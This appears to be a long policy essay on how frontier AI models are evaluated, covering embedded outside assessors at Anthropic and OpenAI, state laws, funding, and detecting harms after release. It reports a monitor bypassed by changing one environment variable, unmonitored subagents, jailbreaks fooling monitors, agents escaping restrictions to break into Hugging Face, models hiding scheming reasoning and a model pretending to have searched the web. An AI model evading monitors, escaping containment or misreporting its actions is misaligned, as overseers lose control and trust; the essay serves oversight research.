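The best argument for in-house evaluation is that some checks have to happen while a model is still in training. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot inform those decisions. A developer can also act at once, as Anthropic did when it stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review. In addition, a developer's staff know which parts of the training might have caused a problem.

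Developers have published results that embarrass them. OpenAI reported that Astra was better at evading its monitors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which the company failed to notice at the time. The second disclosure also counts against in-house evaluation, because the company with the best access to the evidence missed the gap for eleven months.

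The people who run the tests work for a company that loses money if it delays a release. Anthropic accepted such a loss with Mythos, but it could have decided otherwise. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the companies building this technology were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the problem lies more in the companies' culture than in any particular rule. This is one former employee's judgment, but probably few people saw more of how OpenAI turned its test results into public documents.

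A company can also mislead without publishing anything false, because it chooses which results to release and how to explain them. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from that letter, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration was real and explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on once there. Congress had no transcripts of its own to consult.

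Medical researchers face a similar conflict of interest, and many journals require them to register a trial before it starts so that readers can tell if a result is missing. AI developers could publish a list of planned tests and thresholds before they finish training a model. They would need to keep some details secret, since a model might learn to recognise a test from a published description. A list would make it harder for companies to drop an unwelcome result, but they could still choose not to plan certain tests.

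## Outside evaluators: access, independence and legal mandates

An outside evaluator can run tests that a developer would rather avoid. The value of the results depends on what the evaluator can see, how much time and expertise they have, who pays them, and whether they may publish. A problem with any one of these can undermine the others. For example, an expert with full access who needs the company's permission to publish may help the company a great deal without the public learning anything.

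AI companies accept most of this in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence means evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it for money. The list omits adequate time, which evaluators have often lacked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of deadlines so tight that evaluators could hardly be confident in their findings.

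### What an external interface can reveal

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, which lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The developer may give them an unreleased version or one without safety filters. OpenAI has supported tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities including deception, hacking and laboratory planning.

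With this access, evaluators can test whether a finished model can help a novice plan a dangerous experiment, or how easily a jailbreak defeats its refusals. They can learn much less about how the model came to behave as it does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites evidence that a model's reasoning about secretly pursuing its own goals can increase during training and then disappear from view, perhaps because the model has learned to phrase it innocently. In one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote about being under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. To trace such changes, evaluators need versions of the model saved partway through training. Developers could provide these through the same interface with little effort, so evaluators lack them partly because developers choose not to share them.

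No interface lets outside evaluators see how a company uses a model internally, but a questionnaire can help. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered detailed questions about internal use and monitoring, which gave METR unpublished information. But a company's answers describe how it believes its monitoring works, and it may be wrong.

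### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents.

The system monitored traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The evaluator could remove the label by changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. Without the label, the agent's actions were much less likely to reach a monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with only API access could not have found it, because the flaw was not in the model.

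METR also found that Anthropic was not monitoring subagents (agents started by other agents), a bug Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors. These are good results for one person working for three weeks. However, METR's published account doesn't mention checking what happened after an alarm, so it doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic would have reacted in time.

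In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then sent three people to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six after OpenAI agreed to further visits.

The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. Reading the message board alone would have taken one person more than 3,300 hours at ten seconds an entry, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the evaluators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

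More time would not have solved every problem, because the evaluators could not query the model or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from records OpenAI supplied, and asked for a fuller set of transcripts when they saw the limitations of the original one. These records let them describe what the agents had done, but not test whether the model would do it again.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers and evaluators should settle seven questions before an assessment begins: what the evaluators will examine, how they will gather evidence, how long the assessment will last, when it will take place, on what terms the evaluators will work, what they will publish, and whom they will alert if they find a serious problem.

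They want evaluators to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and the alignment of the models. METR's pilot covered part of the monitoring, but nobody seems to have tried an embedded test of the access limits. The evidence should come from systems, staff and documents together, because each can expose gaps in the others. Suppose a log shows that a monitor raised an alarm on a Saturday. An engineer might mention that nobody reads the alarms until Monday, and a live test could show whether the monitor would also catch a new kind of attack.

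Companies keep changing their models, tools and monitoring, so findings soon go out of date. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Visits on fixed dates leave gaps and give a company time to prepare, while surprise visits are hard to arrange if evaluators first need vetting and company laptops. But permanently stationed evaluators may become reluctant to criticise staff they have shared an office with for years. Evaluators could rotate, or colleagues based elsewhere could review their findings, but few organisations have enough staff to do this.

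The contract should settle access rights, how secrets are handled, conflicts of interest, and legal protection for evaluators who test in good faith. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. OpenAI had far more control over the Hugging Face report, since it could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

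Serious problems would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, and to the board if that person did not act. METR's report on the Anthropic pilot describes no agreed next step if Anthropic had refused to fix what METR found.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before admitting outside evaluators, who may learn trade secrets while on site and whose reports may end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's forensic report. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them.

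### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-level access. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic and OpenAI then offered quite different terms.

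| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How long | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate task for each team, which OpenAI has to agree to |
| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or, usually, model architecture | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task |
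| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and can ask for others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms are closer to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

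Anthropic usually withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for those colleagues to check whether the team has become too friendly with Anthropic.

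Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and can publish without approval. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks.

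Even though METR has the right to publish its conclusions, readers may not see the evidence for them. For example, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October study of Anthropic's research.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a different task for each of four assessors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its six evaluators will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

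Goodfire's role is more like a consultant's than an auditor's. It will analyse models' internal workings during training and help OpenAI debug them. It plans to publish what it learns, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes.

The rules on talking to employees are the most restrictive part. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told the team that a monitor had been off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits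 its conclusions, but readers might never learn about the monitor.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, cited by Mother Jones, that METR's task is smaller than the one it had proposed. OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

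thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. This seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Still, no law forced OpenAI to let anyone in, and Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it could not assess.

### Whose questions evaluators answer

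These evaluators all examine the developer, but Kalkar and colleagues doubt that outside evaluation should centre on developers. They warn that independent verification organisations could be captured, coming to serve the companies they should be checking.

A company can capture its evaluators without bribing them. If it chooses them, decides what they see and can decline to invite them back, it has influence over them even if it never threatens to use it. Evaluators and company staff also tend to move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk, so they are likely to overlook some of the same questions.

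Developers' priorities can also shape legislation. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold close to the one in California's SB 53. The delays caused by a faulty triage tool would again fall below the threshold.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to start with how a model is used. An employer might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would need independent verification. Each finding would apply to one service, defined by its version, purpose, users, setting and the people who make the final decision. If a verifier approved a triage tool for adults in one emergency department, the approval would not extend to children, another hospital's patients or next year's version of the model.

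An evaluator of such a tool needs information from both the developer, which knows how it built the model, and the hospital, which keeps the logs and complaints and employs the nurses. Either can hold up the evaluation. When Michigan's state auditor asked the unemployment insurance agency for data on an algorithmic system, the agency relied on an outside vendor for the data, and what it supplied was incomplete and late. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose requiring developers to share information with evaluators of deployed systems.

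They also want evaluators to record their questions and methods before testing. "Insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a company cannot improve its result by withholding records.

Charnock and colleagues explain why evaluators should still examine the developer from the inside. Some risks come from how a developer uses its own models, and nobody can assess them without access to its systems. An audit of a hospital, for example, would not have found the environment variable at Anthropic.

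Evaluators who work inside a company can reach critical findings. METR exposed embarrassing flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in the spring, and Anthropic still let in a larger team in October. But this is one company's record, and without a legal duty to admit evaluators, a less tolerant company could stop inviting its critics.

The charge of neglect is harder to answer, because none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to study how hospitals or banks use the company's models. Charnock and colleagues' minimum programme also concerns internal use, though they want later assessments to cover more. The two kinds of evaluation may not compete much for staff, since people who can defeat a monitor are rarely suited to running a trial with nurses. They are more likely to compete for money and legislators' attention.

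### What the laws require

Of the new US state laws on AI auditing and verification, only Illinois's requires a developer to have an outside evaluation, and it is about catastrophic risk. Connecticut's law covers AI systems in use, but participation is voluntary.

| Law | Status | Who must undergo evaluation | Models or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Models |
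| California SB 813 | In law since September 2026 | Nobody. Verification organisations need the state's designation by 2028. | Mainly models, also systems |
| California AB 1405 | In law since September 2026 | Nobody. AI auditors must register by 2029. | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | In law since May 2026 | Nobody. Companies can volunteer for a pilot. | Systems |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Bill from July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Models |
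| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal) | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, every six months | Models |

Under Illinois's SB 315, a large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements. These include publishing a framework that explains, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Compliance is narrower than safety, so a company with a thin framework might pass. The law also requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but each developer hires its own auditor, and Illinois has until 2028 to work out how such an auditor can be financially independent.

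Under California's SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency designates outside evaluators that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers and deployers don't have to use a designated evaluator. The designation could still help a hospital decide which evaluator to trust, and an insurer might require verification before it covers a triage tool. However, designation is weak evidence of an evaluator's quality until the state has reliable ways to judge evaluators' methods.

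Connecticut can select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against standards that the state sets. Assessment is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. The maker of a triage tool might take part in the hope of some protection if a patient sues. This arrangement is good for patients if the standards are strict, but lenient standards may make it harder for an injured patient to win a case against the maker of a dangerous tool.

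The two federal proposals would make evaluations more frequent than any state does, but both concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, which has support from both parties, the Department of Commerce would license the verification organisations. Under the discussion draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would be mainly responsible for licensing. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection could encourage more organisations to evaluate models, but it would also largely shield evaluators who carelessly missed obvious faults.

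Other states are further behind. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete, and Virginia has asked a commission to study whether verification organisations would be useful. In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. Particular uses are again left to other rules.

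The triage tool's maker would therefore need outside verification only where medical device law requires it. A bank's chatbot or an employer's screening tool may have no comparable check in the United States.

### Who should pay

An evaluation that is expensive for a nonprofit can cost very little relative to the budget of the company being evaluated. The AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation cost about as much as OpenAI planned to spend on compute every four minutes in 2026. The choice of who pays therefore affects the evaluator's independence more than the developer's budget.

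The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks did this with credit rating agencies, which judge how likely an investment is to pay out. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues expect AI companies to shop around in the same way. An evaluator that depends on repeat business can please a client without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier test or describing a worrying result as an area for improvement.

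The credit rating agencies rated large numbers of similar products for investors who mostly wanted a grade, while METR publishes its reasoning for readers who can criticise it. But the conflict of interest is worse in AI, because a flawed evaluation of a rare risk might go unnoticed for years, whereas a wrong credit rating came to light when borrowers stopped paying.

Kalkar and colleagues instead propose a levy that companies would have to pay into a common fund in advance, scaled to their size and the complexity of the work. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. Evaluators would also be barred from selling advice to companies they evaluate, which would rule out combining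 an audit with the kind of debugging that Goodfire does.

The idea comes partly from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Those companies must pay a fee that supports the board, and another public body approves its budget. The comparison is limited because the board inspects auditors' work, while each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The board's example shows that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but not that one administrator can assign all the evaluators well. An administrator with poor judgment could send the wrong specialists to every company at once.

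An evaluator funded by taxes has no reason to please a developer, but it may have to please politicians. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps can harm a government body. They also think it is fairer for the companies that profit from a risky product to pay for checking it. Medicines have had a mixed system since 1992, in which drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's review of their products, but the FDA decides whether a product is safe to sell.

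For large developers, a compulsory levy looks better than letting each company pick its own evaluator. A levy on deployers is harder to design. A small hospital that had to pay every time it tried a new tool might stop trying new tools, or stop telling anyone about them. The developer of the underlying model could pay most of that cost, since it earns money from every hospital that uses the model.

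### Who is able to evaluate

The pool of evaluators a fund could pay is currently small, and many of them have close ties to the developers. Nobody yet certifies AI evaluators, and no existing institution could do so. Kalkar and colleagues also want each designation to cover only particular kinds of work, so that an organisation with a record in classroom tutoring software would not automatically qualify to assess hacking abilities.

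People with the right knowledge may still lack the means to use it. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. The institute's researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but nothing in the published record shows that they ran the models themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the computers, data, money and model access it needs.

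They applied this distinction to twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa and to the ten institutes involved in three international tests. African researchers often supplied languages, data and tasks while others controlled the resources. Researchers who designed an evaluation but did not control what it ran on never achieved more than partial independence. There was a similar division in the international tests, whose members were mostly wealthy. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

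The study relies on published documents, and its twelve projects cannot represent all of Africa. A missing record does not prove that the Kenyan team couldn't run the models. The distinction is still useful outside Africa. METR and Redwood Research wrote their own report on the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI controlled the model, the data and the building. A hospital that wants to test its triage tool has the patients and nurses, but it may need the developer's permission to run the same model again after an update.

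Evaluators also need to be able to repeat their work. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but computing credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. A team in Nairobi that relies on such credits might test a health chatbot in Kiswahili this year and be unable to afford the same test when the next version comes out.

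## Finding harms after release

Even an evaluator with full access and plenty of money can run only a limited number of tests. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, 10,000 tests equal about nine seconds of ordinary use. A failure too rare to appear in those tests can still affect thousands of people a day, so someone has to keep looking for failures after release.

### What a clean test result rules out

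Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much a test without failures can establish. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To see why, suppose every test has the same probability p of failing. The probability that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)^n. The rule finds the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

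(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 failures a day in 100 million daily conversations. It might also be zero, and the tests can't show which. The developer would need 300 million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure a day. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, or 46,000 failures a day in this example.

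The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the developer doesn't change the system afterwards. A thousand rewordings of one question therefore count for much less than a thousand independent tests. Above all, the tests have to resemble real use, and they often don't. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the items in every group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

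Drug researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a trial in which 6,000 patients take a drug for six months, or 3,000 patient-years. If nobody suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one case per 1,000 patient-years. If the normal rate is one per 100,000, the trial can only rule out a risk more than 100 times higher than normal.

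Developers can learn more by simulating real conversations than by counting tests that find no failures. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They used the failure rate in these replies to predict the rate after release, and the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. The method can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about ten times a day in a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

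Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful reply, then use the most dangerous prompts to forecast what would happen with a larger number of prompts. Their forecasts cover up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. For 10,000 tests, that is 10 million prompts, or about two and a half hours of use in the same example. Both methods examine the model's replies, so neither would show what a user did after reading one.

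### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The app scores photographs of the patient's face, takes medical history into account and picks one of eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

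Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends the prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors check a sample of at least 10%, weekly according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* and monthly according to HealthDay. Before supervision can loosen, doctors must agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions, and the app must not have missed any "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains.

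The first 100 patients are well protected, because a doctor can stop a bad prescription. Their cases can also expose common errors. But if the doctors find no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The evidence on hard stops is weaker, because only some patients have a reason to be refused, such as pregnancy. If the first 100 include ten such patients and the app catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of them in the long run. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is a poor approximation for so few cases.) The 95% agreement threshold is also not very strict. An app that disagreed with doctors about 10% of patients in the long run would have about a 6% chance of passing on its first 100.

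If the app made no serious mistakes with the first 500 patients, the upper limit on its rate of serious mistakes would fall to 0.6%. That could still mean 60 serious mistakes if 10,000 people later used the app. The 400 patients whose prescriptions doctors review afterwards may also start a treatment before a doctor corrects it. If the doctors rely on the same photographs and answers as the app, they may make the same mistakes, for example when a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy or has a skin disease that looks like acne.

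Spot checks are good at finding frequent errors but often miss rare ones. Say the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 100. If 5% of the prescriptions were wrong, the doctors would almost certainly notice in the first month. An error in one prescription out of 1,000 would happen about once a month, and doctors would have only a 10% chance of seeing it each time. After ten months, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that no doctor had seen it.

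None of these reviews shows what the cream did to the patient's skin, so the state depends on other rules to find out. Patients have weekly check-ins and the company sends the state monthly reports, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The company must also report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. But a patient with a bad reaction may simply cancel the subscription and see another doctor, who has no particular reason to tell Nolla. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. Nolla could search more thoroughly and follow more patients for longer by phoning a random sample of those who have left.

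In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information about the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. These results have a similar gap because they describe doctors' opinions when they reviewed the case, not the patients' health afterwards.

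The acne pilot is still a sensible design for its purpose. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, points out that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the state can accept some uncertainty about those. But treating the same 500 patients as evidence for a riskier drug would be a mistake. KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control, where a rare side effect such as a blood clot can kill. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about this kind of "scope creep" in the Doctronic pilot, since a company may face less scrutiny when it changes an accepted tool than it did at the start.

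### How harm comes to light

Once a system is in use, people can learn about harm in at least seven ways:

| Channel | What it can reveal | Speed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage logs | Bad replies across millions of conversations | Hours, if a monitor already looks for the problem | What users did next |
| Deployer's own checks | What happened to its patients or customers | Weeks to months | Rare harms, and causes inside the model |
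| Mandatory incident reports | Serious cases the company knows about | A day in Nolla's case | Cases nobody connects with the system |
| Public incident databases | Cases from the press and from people who submit them | Often slow, because editors check each case | Harms that attract no attention |
| Researchers | Patterns across many users | Months to years | Private conversations, unless somebody shares them |
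| Journalists | Individual stories and leaked documents | Hours to months | Slow or undramatic harms |
| Lawsuits | Internal records that a court orders a company to produce | Often years | Small harms, and cases that settle early |

Usage logs are the only practical way to find some problems. Users can't tell when a model has used its browser as a calculator, and journalists are unlikely to report it. But even a developer's analysis can leave out some uses of a model. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everything that other companies send through the API, which would include a hospital's triage tool.

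Users can spot conspicuous failures without systematic analysis. In July 2025 xAI relaxed the safety filters of its chatbot Grok, which then produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. According to Stanford HAI, screenshots spread across X within hours, after which xAI removed the messages and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Harm that develops in a private relationship with a chatbot takes longer to find. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose work Stanford HAI summarises, studied more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of the companion app Replika. They found harms including harassment, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Because users chose what to post, the excerpts cannot be used to estimate how often these harms occur.

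A lawsuit can uncover records that a company would never give to a researcher, if the injured person has the right to sue. Mello found Doctronic's contract with Utah unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. The acne app's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. Someone with a serious injury could therefore still sue, but few people would sue over a minor injury such as a month of peeling skin.

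### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. This 55% rise doesn't show that AI became more harmful.

The database does not record how often people used AI, so it cannot be used alone to calculate the rate of harms per use. If use doubled between the two years, incidents per use fell by about 22%. The database also contains only incidents that somebody noticed, linked to AI and submitted. Its editors check each case, which keeps the quality high but favours English-language news and prominent events. More reporters covering AI would increase the number of recorded incidents even if nothing else changed. Cases also differ in size, but a fake shop that cheats thousands of people may count the same as one wrongful arrest.

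The number of incidents counted depends heavily on the method. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents automatically from news in several languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts have risen sharply, which is a good reason to investigate, but a hospital could not use either to work out how risky its triage tool is. If that tool made patients wait too long in 100 hospitals, neither collection might have an entry for it, because each delay would look like the result of an ordinary busy night.

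Drug regulators encourage doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, because a cluster of strange cases can reveal a danger that no trial was large enough to find. But as Hammad and colleagues explain, official guidance advises companies not to use the rate of these reports to state how common a side effect is. AI incident databases should be treated the same way. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but someone still has to measure how often it does.

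### What the developer knows and what the hospital knows

When a model causes harm in a hospital, the developer and the hospital can each have part of the explanation without realising it. The developer knows when it changed the model, what else changed in the update and whether other customers have complained, and the hospital knows which patients got worse and what the nurses did. If a triage tool starts to overlook a certain abbreviation after an update, for example, the hospital may notice more delays but blame a staff shortage, while the developer sees nothing unusual in its logs. Published research offers little help, since Strauss and colleagues found few papers from companies or universities on models in use.

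Even a hospital that checks carefully may need months to notice a change. Take the emergency department where the triage tool misses 18 critical patients a year, or 1.5 a month. Suppose an update doubles this to three a month. Even with the old version, the hospital would see three or more misses in about one month out of five, so one such month is weak evidence that the tool has become worse. After six months it would have 18 misses instead of the expected nine, which is very unlikely to be chance, but by then nine more patients than expected would have waited too long.

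If ten such hospitals pooled their results, they would see about 30 misses in the first month instead of the expected 15, and could raise the alarm straight away. They would have 15 extra delays between them, compared with 90 if each waited six months. They would all have to define a miss in the same way and know which version of the tool they were running. The tool's maker is well placed to collect the figures, but it also has the most to lose from them. A shared evaluation team would have less of a conflict of interest.

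Most deployers are probably not ready for this. Studies like those of Epic's sepsis models come from hospitals with the staff to carry out such research, so they can't show how many other hospitals test what they buy. Many organisations were still using Epic's original model years after the critical Michigan study, but that doesn't show whether they had tested it on their own patients. Some may have done so and been satisfied.

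Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders about their organisations' responsible AI practices. On a four-point scale, where 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place, organisations averaged 2.3 in 2025. The main obstacles were lack of knowledge (59%) and lack of money (48%). Only 8% reported any AI incident, the same share as the year before, but this is not very reassuring because an organisation that never checks for incidents would also report none. Among those that did report incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

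### Letting researchers see usage data

If companies shared usage data, as Strauss and colleagues propose, outside researchers could look for harms that developers overlook or prefer not to publish. One serious objection is that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Deleting names may not be enough to protect them, because someone who describes a rare disease and a small town is easy to identify. The other objection is that usage data contain trade secrets, from which a rival could learn what customers want and where the product fails.

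Researchers can avoid much of the privacy problem by asking for consent first. WildChat, a public dataset, contains anonymised conversations from people who were given free use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 if they explicitly agreed to the release. To test how useful such data are, Williams and colleagues had three newer OpenAI models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations and used the results to predict how often each model would misbehave in real use. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent private logs. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

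An outsider with old, public data can roughly predict how often a chatbot misbehaves. The predictions became somewhat less accurate when the researchers hid the models' private reasoning, as companies usually do, although that difference could be due to chance. Only OpenAI could have run this test, because only OpenAI knew the real rates. Nobody has shown that WildChat works as well for other companies' models, or for agents that edit files and send messages. WildChat also doesn't record what happened to users after their conversations.

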